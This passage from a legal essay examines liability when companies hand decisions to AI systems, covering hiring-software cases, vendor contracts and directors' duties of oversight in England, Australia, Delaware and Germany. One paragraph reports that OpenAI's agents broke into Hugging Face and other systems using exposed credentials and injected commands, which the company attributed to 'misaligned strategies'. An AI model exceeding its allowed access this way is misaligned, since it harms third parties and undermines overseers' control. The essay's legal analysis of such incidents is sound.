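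Agency law matters more when a company hands a task to another company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through software from Workday, which many employers use to screen applicants. Every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that the discrimination statutes did not apply to it because it was a software vendor.

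In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the federal trial court for the Northern District of California allowed part of Mobley's discrimination case against Workday to continue. The court said that employers cannot escape liability by delegating traditional functions such as hiring to a third party. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and the court said Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. It dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those for disparate impact, in which a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever the motive. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that the decision depended heavily on how automated Workday's hiring tools were and how much authority they had.

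In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective claim for age discrimination. Workday estimated that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the relevant period, according to Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List*.

On 22 June 2026 the court held that, under California's employment discrimination law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The court rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. In July the court refused Workday permission for an early appeal on the age claims, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). In September the applicants asked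 the court to let them sue as a class.

None of these rulings found that Workday's tools discriminate. When a court decides whether to dismiss a case, it assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, and Mobley still has to prove his. But the rulings already undermine the idea that delegating a decision moves liability to someone else. If Mobley's theory succeeds, a rejected applicant could have a claim against both the employer and its supplier.

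Workday also disputes the facts. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it says that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. In July 2026, Meta likewise said that people had made the decisions when 26 current and former employees alleged that it had used AI to choose whom to lay off. Both companies deny that AI made the decisions, which suggests that they see little legal advantage in blaming the software. Their defence depends on what people actually decided, and a signature may be poor evidence of that.

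### Strict liability and fault

Strict liability would make many of these arguments unnecessary, but Petrin doubts that it should apply to AI in general, because the risk depends on what the system does. A rule for software that drives lorries would make little sense for software that corrects spelling. He allows that strict liability may be appropriate for particular uses.

Product liability is the nearest existing equivalent, although courts may still consider what a manufacturer could have foreseen when deciding whether a product was defective. Courts also have not resolved how far software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company after a child's suicide. The court also held that releasing the chatbot had created a foreseeable risk, so the defendants owed a duty to take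 precautions. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

In most other cases, a claimant without a contract has to prove fault. The driver whom the insurer's tool flagged for fraud might argue that the insurer should have tested the tool on innocent people, or that somebody should have read the file. Both arguments are about the insurer's own conduct, so blaming the AI is a weak defence. A better one would be that the insurer tested the tool properly and nobody could have expected this error.

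California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. They may still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The statute therefore doesn't create strict liability, and the claimant still has to prove every element of the case.

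### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when a company has delegated the act to a program that has no knowledge or intent. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which it also traded, and B2C2 used software to trade there. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut its trading program off from outside market prices. With few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's software used a fallback price that its programmer had set in advance, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. No person on either side approved the trades. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

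Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it, or should have known. But a program made the sales for B2C2 without human involvement. The majority therefore asked what the programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price as a precaution and did not know that anyone would trade at it by mistake. Quoine lost, although one of the five judges dissented.

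The decision's rule makes sense for a program that follows fixed instructions, because the programmer's intentions determine what it will do. Those intentions reveal much less about what a system that has learned from data will do. If the insurer's tool describes an innocent driver as a fraudster, no programmer chose those words or the circumstances that would produce them. A court could ask what the programmer knew, but often the programmer would have known nothing relevant.

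That leaves the gap Petrin sees in rules that require knowledge or intent. The driver could still claim that the insurer was negligent. But if his claim required proof that the insurer knew its accusation was false, he would probably fail, even though a person who wrote the same words knowing they were false would have been liable.

The gap is clearest in hacking law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, which Dickinson Wright notes is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

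OpenAI has had to answer for conduct of this kind. It has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity. The agents used exposed passwords or other credentials to get past access controls, and injected commands into databases. Dickinson Wright also lists an Australian government website containing health information among the agents' targets. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack by saying that its models had turned to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI owes the affected organisations an explanation even if nobody there wanted any of this to happen.

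The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute and unfair competition law, and says that the company cannot avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the claim, and points to its published technical report, its decision to slow development and a model that it held back. AB 316 may prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove intent where a statute requires it.

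There are other ways to narrow the gap. A court could add together what different employees knew and find that the company knew something no single employee did. At the insurer, for example, an analyst might have seen the false fraud warnings while a manager knew that the tool was sending them to garages. This does not help if nobody had seen the warnings. A company's first incident also makes its second harder to excuse, because the company then knows what its system can do. If it keeps using the system unchanged, a court may find it reckless, which is enough for some offences but not for those that require intent.

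Congress may change the rule for hacking. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a proposed bipartisan law under which both the developers of AI agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. How much it would help depends on the state of mind it requires. If the law still required proof that the company knew about the hack, the main problem would remain.

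### What a supplier's contract can change

After a lawsuit, the insurer will probably contact its supplier first. A guide to AI vendor contracts on Mondaq recommends asking who can be sued, who controlled the conduct that created the risk, and who agreed to pay. Each question may point to a different set of companies.

Suppose the insurer pays $100,000 a year for its summariser, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. An update causes the tool to refuse 400 valid claims worth $2,000 each. The insurer owes its customers $800,000. Even if the update was entirely the supplier's fault, the insurer can recover only $100,000 and must bear the other $700,000 plus the cost of investigating. The customers never signed the supplier's contract, so the cap does not reduce what the insurer owes them.

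According to Mondaq's guide, most AI vendor agreements still rely heavily on terms designed for ordinary subscription software. An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss, may protect the customer against copyright or patent claims but not against discrimination claims. Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the supplier. That matters more after *Mobley*, because a rejected applicant might sue the supplier directly, and the supplier might then seek reimbursement from the employer. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can determine who ultimately pays, but it does not prevent an outsider from suing the provider for the provider's own wrong.

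There are good reasons to let companies divide costs between themselves. A small supplier may be unable to insure against every decision its customers make with its product, and a customer that is an insurance company knows more about its own claims than the supplier does. A high price or a low cap on the supplier's liability may be a fair exchange. Dividing costs this way works less well when the supplier controls the model and its updates but the customer bears nearly all the losses, because the supplier has less reason to prevent them.

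The insurer also owes more than money. A customer may want to know why it refused her claim, and the insurer may need test results or details of the latest update to find out. If its contract gives it no right to that information, it can pay her in full and still be unable to explain the refusal.

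## What directors may delegate and what they must keep

The insurer's customers can claim against the insurer, but normally not against its directors. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so those who sue them are usually the company, a liquidator, shareholders acting on the company's behalf, or a regulator. Any of these would have to show that the directors themselves failed in their duties.

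An insurer's directors have to delegate, and company law generally lets them, but they keep the duty to supervise how others do the work. Judges developed this rule for human delegates, and it is not obvious how it applies when directors delegate to software.

### The duty to supervise

The best-known English statement of the rule followed the collapse of Barings, then Britain's oldest investment bank, in February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, was supposed to profit from small price differences between markets. Barings in London sent him about £300 million to fund the trades, which lost £827 million. According to the University of Zurich's *Directors’ Duties*, a case study of the litigation, Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades. Although his reported profits were unusually high, nobody objectively assessed what he was doing or challenged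 his growing requests for money.

In *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, Mr Justice Jonathan Parker set out three propositions. Directors have a continuing duty, together and individually, to know enough about the company's business to do their job. They may delegate functions to people below them and trust those people to a reasonable extent, but delegating "does not absolve a director from the duty to supervise". How much supervision a director owes depends on the facts, including the director's role. The judge disqualified three directors from managing companies for periods of four to six years.

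The warning sign at Barings looked like good news, and the same could happen at the insurer, where the summariser's effect might appear in the board papers only as a fall in the cost of claims. A director who was supervising would ask whether the handlers had become more efficient or the company had started refusing claims it ought to pay.

The Barings judge could find the directors unfit to manage a company without proof that they had caused a loss. A claim for damages requires that proof, as the Court of Appeal's *Lexi Holdings Plc v Luqman & Ors* (2009) illustrates. Two sisters sat on the board of a lending company and did nothing while their brother, the managing director, stole nearly £60 million. The trial judge found that they had breached their duties but that this had made almost no difference, because their brother lied so well that he would have persuaded them nothing was wrong.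 The Court of Appeal disagreed. The sisters knew that he had convictions for dishonesty and that the family could not have lent the company the sums shown in its accounts, so they should have been wary of his explanations. The court held one sister liable for about £42 million and the other for about £37 million.

The reasoning is also relevant when a board asks an AI system, or a manager who repeats its answer, why claims costs have fallen. Directors have less excuse for accepting the explanation without checking it if they know that language models can produce fluent but false ones.

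Australian law has a similar rule, and the Federal Court's decision in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011) shows how far it extends. The directors of the Centro property group had approved annual reports that classified about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. Mr Justice Middleton described the directors as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody suggested that they had been wrong to trust the people who prepared the accounts. They had still breached their duty of care, because the law required them to approve the accounts themselves and they knew, or should have known, enough about the debts to notice the mistakes on a careful reading.

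The judge did not expect the directors to master the accounting standards or prepare the accounts. By analogy, a director shouldn't need to know how a language model works, but should compare management's reports about it with what she already knows about the business. The analogy is limited because company law requires directors to approve the accounts but generally doesn't require them to approve a claims tool.

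The court in *Healey* also quoted factors from an earlier case that help to decide whether delegation was reasonable. They include whether directors can properly leave the function to others, how risky it is, whether the delegate seems competent and trustworthy, and whether anything should have prompted the director to ask questions. A board can leave a $2,000 claim to a handler, but a tool that influences every claim can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so the board should consider the total risk across all claims.

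### Four provisions of Australian law

Australia has written much of this into its Corporations Act. *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) examines how the Act applies when directors or their delegates use AI. Andrew Bell's views carry weight because he is Chief Justice of New South Wales, but they are not binding because he gave them in a lecture. He said he would mostly raise questions without answering them, because they might later come before him in court.

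Section 198D allows directors to delegate any of their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. Bell concludes that directors cannot use this section to delegate directly to an AI system, because it is not a person. The insurer's board could authorise its claims manager to settle claims, but it could not pass a resolution giving that power to the summariser.

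Section 190 makes each director responsible for what the delegate does with the power, as if the directors had exercised it themselves. A director can escape this responsibility by showing two things:

- She believed on reasonable grounds, "at all times", that the delegate would use the power in line with directors' duties and the company's constitution.
- She believed in good faith and on reasonable grounds, after making any inquiries the circumstances called for, that the delegate was reliable and competent to use the power.

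The words "at all times" matter to Erpenbach's argument because a director who checked the claims manager's record when appointing her, and never thought about it again, may have had reasonable grounds at first but lost them since.

Under section 189, if a director relies on advice or information from an employee, a professional adviser, a fellow director or a board committee, a court will presume that her reliance was reasonable if she acted in good faith and made her own assessment of it. For employees and professional advisers, she must also have reasonable grounds to believe that they are competent in the matter. Bell reads the section as requiring a human source. He also asks how a director could independently assess an AI system's advice when she may be unable to find out what data it used or how it reached its answer.

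Directors' inability to inspect how an AI system reaches its output may be a smaller problem than it looks, because they cannot inspect a human adviser's brain either. They assess advice by comparing it with other evidence and with what they know about the company, and they can do the same with an AI system's output. But they lose the ability to question an adviser who has a professional reputation at stake and can explain what she actually did.

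The business judgment rule in section 180(2) protects a director's honest commercial decisions even if they turn out badly. The director must have no material personal interest in the matter, must have informed herself to the extent she reasonably believed appropriate, and must rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. She must have reasoned about the decision, even if her reasoning is unconvincing. Bell thought it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI system's recommendation could rely on the rule. Earlier cases also require a conscious decision, so the rule does not protect a director who never considered what safeguards the summariser needed.

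The same rule may give directors a reason to use AI. Bell discusses academics who argue that a board may need to consult AI tools to be properly informed, because the tools can find and analyse so much more information. He thinks expecting directors to consult everything available online would go too far, and that they should ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. That seems sensible. A director can use AI to test her reasoning, provided she has first thought about the decision herself.

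A director who loses one of these protections has not necessarily breached her duty. If section 189 does not apply, she can still try to show that her reliance was reasonable, but without a presumption in her favour. If the business judgment rule does not apply, the court asks whether she took the care a reasonable director in her position would have taken. A director who relied on an AI system could pass that test, especially if the decision was minor and she had good evidence that the system was accurate.

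### When the delegate uses AI

In the hardest and most likely case in Bell's lecture, a board delegates a power to a manager, as the Act allows, and the manager lets an AI system do the work. Bell asks whether the directors must believe that the manager is competent at the task, at using AI, or both. He also asks whether this is "in substance" a delegation to AI, which the Act does not allow and for which section 190 would not protect the directors.

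Suppose the insurer's board authorises its claims manager to settle claims of up to $50,000. She has twenty years' experience and an excellent record. At first she uses the summariser to save her staff time. Eventually, without the board's knowledge, she settles most claims on its recommendations and nobody reads the files.

On one reading, the delegate is still the manager, because the board gave the power to a person. Under section 190, the directors then have a defence if they had good grounds for trusting her and nothing suggested a problem. This reading follows the wording of the Act closely, but it may let the directors escape responsibility for decisions that no human was making.

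If a court instead looked at the substance, it would find that the power had passed to the software and the directors could not rely on section 190. This would discourage boards from using a manager's name to cover an automated process, but it seems harsh on directors who validly delegated to a competent person and could not have known what she did afterwards.

The better answer may depend on what the directors knew or should have found out. If they approved the manager's appointment knowing that she would pass every decision to the tool, they should not be able to rely on her experience in deciding claims, because they never expected her to use it. If they reasonably expected her to decide, the Act's wording favours them, but their belief in her competence would need to cover how she was likely to work. In a company that has bought an AI claims tool, directors probably could not reasonably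 judge a claims manager reliable without asking how she uses it.

Bell similarly says that a director would have to justify trusting a delegate who relied on AI, given what people now know about its errors, biases and tendency to agree with its users. He also suggests that boards require management to disclose when it has used AI to prepare reports and recommendations, what checks it made, and whether it considers the results reliable. This disclosure would help with board papers, but the insurer's individual claims decisions never appear in them, so the board would need a separate report on how its staff make those decisions.

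English companies can also control this through their articles of association, which are their internal rules. Provisions quoted by Outer Temple Chambers (2022) let a delegate pass directors' powers on to somebody else only if the directors have specified that this is allowed. A board could apply the same approach to software. When it gives the claims manager her authority, it could state which decisions she or her staff must make personally and which they may automate. She could still ignore that limit, but she could not claim that the board had failed to set it.

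### Relying on advice in Delaware and Germany

Delaware's equivalent of section 189 is section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law. It protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely in good faith on anyone else the company has selected with reasonable care, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise.

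An AI system is unlikely to count as one of these "other people", but its output could qualify indirectly. If the insurer's head of claims presents an AI-drafted report, the directors are relying on her. Figures the system enters in the company's accounts or claims database might count as the company's records. The supplier could also qualify as an expert on its own product, but that would not make it an expert on whether the insurer should pay a particular claim.

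In each case the directors must still act in good faith. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Delaware law does not protect blind reliance. He thinks section 141(e) may offer little protection to a board that adopts an AI system to monitor critical risks, delegates all oversight of it and never reconsiders whether this is reasonable. This is his reading of the statute, and he does not cite a case in which a court has applied it to AI.

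Germany sets stricter conditions, at least for legal advice. In its 2011 *ISION* decision, the Federal Court of Justice considered whether board members could avoid liability for an unlawful share issue because they had taken advice. It held that directors who lack the necessary expertise may rely on advice if they get it from an independent professional qualified in the matter, give that adviser a full account of the company's circumstances and the relevant documents, and carefully check the advice for plausibility.

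An AI system does not meet the first condition, because it is not a member of a profession. The second is easier to meet, since the insurer could give a language model far more documents than a lawyer would have time to read, although somebody would still have to know which facts were relevant. Directors can check plausibility without repeating the legal analysis, by asking whether the adviser understood the facts, answered the question and avoided contradicting herself. They could ask the same about a memo written by AI. But a memo can pass all these tests and still cite a case that does not exist, which is one reason for wanting a qualified person to take responsibility for it.

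A lawyer who uses AI to draft her advice, checks it and adopts it as her own should therefore satisfy *ISION*. If she forwards the draft unread, the directors face much the same problem as in Bell's hard case, because she has not assessed the advice herself. *ISION* concerned a legal question, so it does not settle how German courts would treat an AI-generated commercial forecast.

English courts also consider more than who gave the advice. In 2024 the High Court gave judgment against former directors of the failed retailer BHS. The Law Gazette's *Rowley and Wright (the joint liquidators), BHS Group Ltd (in liquidation)* explains that professional advice helps a director to show reasonable care, but its weight depends on what the company asked the adviser to do, what information it provided and what the adviser assumed. If the insurer's summariser was really being used to recommend refusals,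 an audit of how well it summarises would carry little weight.

The independence condition guards against advisers who tell clients what they want to hear, and a recent Delaware case shows why that matters with AI. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought a studio and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if its games sold well. As Bell recounts, Krafton's chief executive wanted to get out of the deal. The company's lawyers warned him that dismissing the studio's key employees would not cancel the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. He then turned to ChatGPT and followed nearly all of its recommendations, and the court found that Krafton had breached the contract. The case was not about directors' duties, but he would have struggled to argue that he relied on expert advice, because the company's lawyers had advised against what he did.

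### The duty of oversight in Delaware

A director who supervises carelessly may breach her duty of care, but in Delaware she will often owe no damages, because the law allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying for careless mistakes. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains that a charter cannot excuse a breach of the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith. Claimants who want damages for poor oversight therefore usually have to prove disloyalty.

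The Delaware Court of Chancery described this kind of claim in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid large sums after its employees broke the law. Directors can be liable only if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting information or controlling risks, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

In *Stone v Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed both grounds and held that each requires bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The claim against its directors failed because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though the system had not worked well enough.

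*Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) made the first ground more demanding for risks that are central to a company's business. Three people died after a listeria outbreak in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. The claimant alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to continue because safety was critical for a company that made only ice cream, and compliance by managers was no substitute for a board-level reporting system.

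In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. The officer in that case was the former head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. This matters for AI because an officer is more likely than a director to see how staff use a system. At the insurer, the head of claims could be sued for breaching this duty even if the directors did not know anything was wrong.

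No case in this line concerned AI. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) expect that AI cases may develop as cybersecurity cases did. They quote a 2021 decision in which the Court of Chancery said that corporate governance "must evolve" to deal with cybersecurity risks. But the court dismissed the claim in that case, which suggests that directors' duties can grow even if directors are rarely held liable for breaching them.

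The insurer's directors would probably escape liability too. Paying valid claims is central to an insurer's business, so *Marchand* suggests that the board needs its own reports on how the company decides them. If the board receives such reports every quarter, a plaintiff will find the first ground hard to prove. The second requires that the directors consciously ignored a warning. Matera's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that directors cannot do this if the warning never reached them, and the insurer's directors received none.

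Matera adds that AI can also stop a warning from reaching the board. Suppose the insurer uses a second AI system to sort complaints and send only the serious ones to directors. The number it sends falls by half, while the regulator reports that complaints about the insurer have doubled. Either figure alone might be unremarkable, but the difference between them suggests that the sorting system is failing. Directors who saw both figures and did nothing would be much closer to bad faith. Bafus and her colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with outside sources, which directors can make without understanding how either system works.

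An English or Australian court could therefore find the insurer's directors careless because they never asked how the tool was being used. A Delaware court would hold them liable for the same failure only if they knew they were neglecting their duty.

### If AI is only a tool

A board might object that using AI is not delegation, because AI is just a more powerful tool. A company that calculates its premiums with a spreadsheet delegates nothing to it. The head of Australia's corporate regulator, whom Bell quotes, has said that AI can be used well or badly "like any tool". The law appears to support the objection, since neither American agency law nor Australia's section 198D recognises software as a delegate.

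The objection is probably right that the tool isn't a delegate in law, but that doesn't help the board. The directors can't rely on the tool's competence as a defence under section 190, because that defence covers only delegates. The claims manager also can't say that the tool made the decision and she merely passed it on.

It also leaves open whether a person is making the decision. A spreadsheet can determine an outcome as completely as a language model can. If a bank refuses every loan applicant who scores below 600 on a spreadsheet, the staff who send the refusal letters are not making decisions, although somebody chose that score and cutoff. With the insurer's tool, it may be impossible to identify anyone who chose the rule. The practical question for the board is therefore whether a person still makes the decision, whatever software is involved.

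A system's formal status is a poor guide to how much power directors have delegated to it. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that an algorithm called Vital had joined its board. Vital could observe but not vote. But Bell quotes the firm's managing director as saying that the board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions without Vital's corroboration. If the board kept to that agreement, it had delegated to Vital the power to block any investment, though the humans could still reject one that Vital supported.

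California's privacy regulations contain a more useful test, although they were not written for company law. As Akin Gump explains, they cover systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it independently along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The insurer's handlers have that authority and may well understand the output, but they fail the second condition when they approve a refusal without opening the file.

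A company can also test this directly by checking whether a different output would have led to a different decision. The insurer could take 100 closed claims known to be valid, change the tool's recommendation on each to "refuse", and give them to handlers who have not seen them before. Refusing eighty would show that the tool is making the decisions, while refusing only five would show that the handlers still are. Counting how often handlers agree with the tool in their normal work would not show this, because a careful handler will usually agree with an accurate tool.

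The test is imperfect because handlers may take more care if they suspect someone is checking. There is also no obvious number at which using a tool becomes delegating to it. Thirty refusals out of 100 might be tolerable for a tool that sorts post, but they would be alarming for one that decides whether a family can repair its house. For claims, a board could reasonably set a low limit and require the manager to report any result above it.

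## What a clean record proves about oversight

The insurer could test its handlers with altered recommendations, but its board usually sees just the file, which contains the register entry, risk rating, minutes and signed-off claims. Erpenbach's third premise is that such a file is evidence of diligence but not a substitute for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often companies with no real oversight produce a file that looks the same, which the board cannot learn from the file itself.

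### Comparing real and nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal when people complete the forms but nobody would catch a bad decision. A document is evidence of real oversight only to the extent that it is more likely to exist when oversight is real than when it is nominal.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor visits 200 companies that use AI to decide claims. Half have real oversight and half have nominal oversight, but she doesn't know which are which. She finds clean files at 95 of the companies with real oversight and 80 of those without it. A clean file therefore raises the probability that a company has real oversight from 50% to about 54% (95 of 175).

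She then looks for a record that somebody refused to approve a use of the tool, or reversed one of its decisions, because a check had found a problem. Suppose 60 of the companies with real oversight have such a record and only 10 of the others do. If she finds one, the chance that oversight is real rises to 60 out of 70, or about 86%.

| What the auditor finds | Companies with real oversight (of 100) | Companies with nominal oversight (of 100) | Chance that oversight is real |
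|---|---|---|---|
| A clean file | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| No clean file | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| A recorded refusal or reversal | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| No recorded refusal or reversal | 40 | 90 | 31% |

On these figures, a missing file is much more informative than a clean one, so regulators have good reason to require files even though having one proves little. If a clean file and an absence of refusals are independent within each group, finding both lowers the chance of real oversight to about 35%, so the auditor should be less confident than when she arrived.

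The result also depends on her starting estimate. If only 20% of the companies had real oversight, a clean file would raise the chance that a company had it to 23%, and a recorded refusal would raise it to 60%. Actual frequencies would be hard to collect, because someone would have to find out which companies had real oversight without relying on their files.

Documents are therefore strong evidence of oversight when they would be hard to produce unless somebody had checked. At the insurer, these might include records of a launch that the risk team delayed for two months, records of a payment to a customer after a handler overturned a refusal, or a handler's note citing a page that the summary had left out. A sign-off is weak evidence because every claim has one, whether or not the handler opened the file. If the software requires a click before it will close a claim, having thousands of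 sign-offs doesn't make the evidence stronger.

Refusals are limited evidence too. A spelling corrector may never give anyone a reason to refuse, and an accurate claims tool will give fewer reasons than a bad one. Companies may also start staging refusals once they learn that auditors look for them. If 40 of the 100 companies with nominal oversight recorded a refusal, finding one would raise the chance of real oversight only to 60%. The auditor would then have to check what happened after the refusal, since a bank transfer to a customer is harder to fake than a paragraph in the minutes.

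### Boeing's missing bolts

A company's lawyer might answer that directors keep records to protect themselves in court, and that good records often do so regardless of what an auditor thinks of them. A recent Delaware case supports this view.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX that had just reached 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Justice Morgan Zurn's opinion in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) recounts what investigators found. Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers had to open the plug by removing four bolts, and nobody on the job that day had experience doing this. They replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts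 back. They then closed the plug without a quality inspection and without recording that they had removed anything.

Boeing's board, by contrast, had many records. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the directors over their oversight of safety. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million and required a new board Aerospace Safety Committee. Independent directors with relevant expertise sat on this committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks. Between them, the directors heard about inexperienced workers, Spirit's defects, debris left inside aircraft, work done out of sequence, poor control of tools, retaliation against staff and faulty record-keeping.

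After the accident, three public pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers on Boeing's behalf. Because such a claim belongs to the company, shareholders must normally ask the board to bring it. They can skip this step if they allege specific facts showing that the board could not consider the request impartially. The funds argued that most of the directors could not be impartial because they were likely to be liable themselves. The funds devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports that the board and its committees had received over three years, and treated nearly every one as a red flag.

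Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. In her account of the law, a red flag has to warn directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It also has to concern something similar to what later went wrong. The reports failed this test for different reasons:

- The shortage of experienced workers and the repairs to Spirit's parts were mostly business risks, which directors have wide discretion to manage.
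- The funds did not allege that debris, unapproved parts, poor tool control or retaliation had contributed to the accident.
- Some workers had wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. The directors learned in 2023 that efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But the same reports described management's work on causes, training and monitoring, so Zurn saw a continuing risk that management was addressing.
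- The yearly compliance reports mentioned investigations and formal notices from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The funds did not show that the directors knew any of these concerned records of removed parts.

The funds also argued that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn pointed out that management had repeatedly delayed the targets when problems arose.

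Zurn relied on a modest standard from earlier cases. Directors meet their baseline duty if they "try" to set up a reasonable system for monitoring and reporting to the board, and to attend to it. Neither a failed attempt nor gross negligence amounts to bad faith. She also worried that the funds' theory would turn extensive reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Her worry is sensible, because directors who could be sued over every report would have a reason to ask for fewer.

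The lawyer is therefore right about the directors' personal exposure. But her example does not refute Erpenbach's premise, because the court and the auditor were comparing different possibilities. Regular safety meetings are much more likely when directors are trying than when they have consciously given up, so the records were strong evidence against bad faith. They were much weaker evidence that Boeing had its factories under control. Zurn accepted that poor manufacturing had apparently caused the accident, and after a later audit the FAA alleged 97 instances of noncompliance.

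Her treatment of the FAA notices is the hardest part of the decision to accept. The document missing from the door-plug job was a removal record, and Boeing later acknowledged in its plea agreement that the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 relating to its policy on removals. A careful director who read that the FAA had sent formal notices would have asked what they were about. Failing to ask may be careless, but Delaware directors seldom have to pay damages for carelessness. The rule could therefore make a vague report safer for directors than a specific one. At the insurer, a line in the board papers about "two regulatory enquiries" would expose directors to less liability than a line naming the summariser.

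The dismissal did not resolve claims that the directors misled shareholders about Boeing's safety oversight. A federal court had already allowed those claims to proceed, and Zurn treated them as a separate question.

### When the record shows that directors knew

Eleven months before the Boeing decision, the same court let a claim against a bank's directors continue. In *Brewer v Turner*, a shareholder of Regions Financial wants its directors to repay the $191 million that the company paid regulators for three years of illegal overdraft fees (Reynolds, 2025, *Chancellor Rules Bank Directors Who Didnt Act on Illegal Overdraft Issue*).

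The board had hired a law firm to investigate the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Regions Financial Directors Must Face $191 Million Lawsuit* (2025). But Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that a whistleblower's complaint could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could add up to one. She also thought the shareholder's complaint supported an inference that the directors had put off ending the fees for a year and a half while they looked for revenue to replace them. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, as Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings* explains. The shareholder still has to prove her allegations.

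In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues think Zurn took a narrower view of directors' liability than McCormick had. They also acknowledge that the facts differed, which may explain most of the result. Boeing's directors knew about problems that management was trying to fix, while Regions' directors allegedly knew that a practice was illegal and kept it going for the money.

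In a case like *Brewer*, thorough records can help the shareholder. Suppose the insurer's minutes show that the directors learned in March that the summariser was refusing valid claims, but kept using it until December because it was saving money. More thorough minutes would make it easier to prove what the directors knew and why they waited.

### What shareholders may inspect

Shareholders must allege specific facts before a court will order the company to disclose its documents. To find those facts, they often use section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect the company's books and records. The pension funds obtained Boeing's board papers this way.

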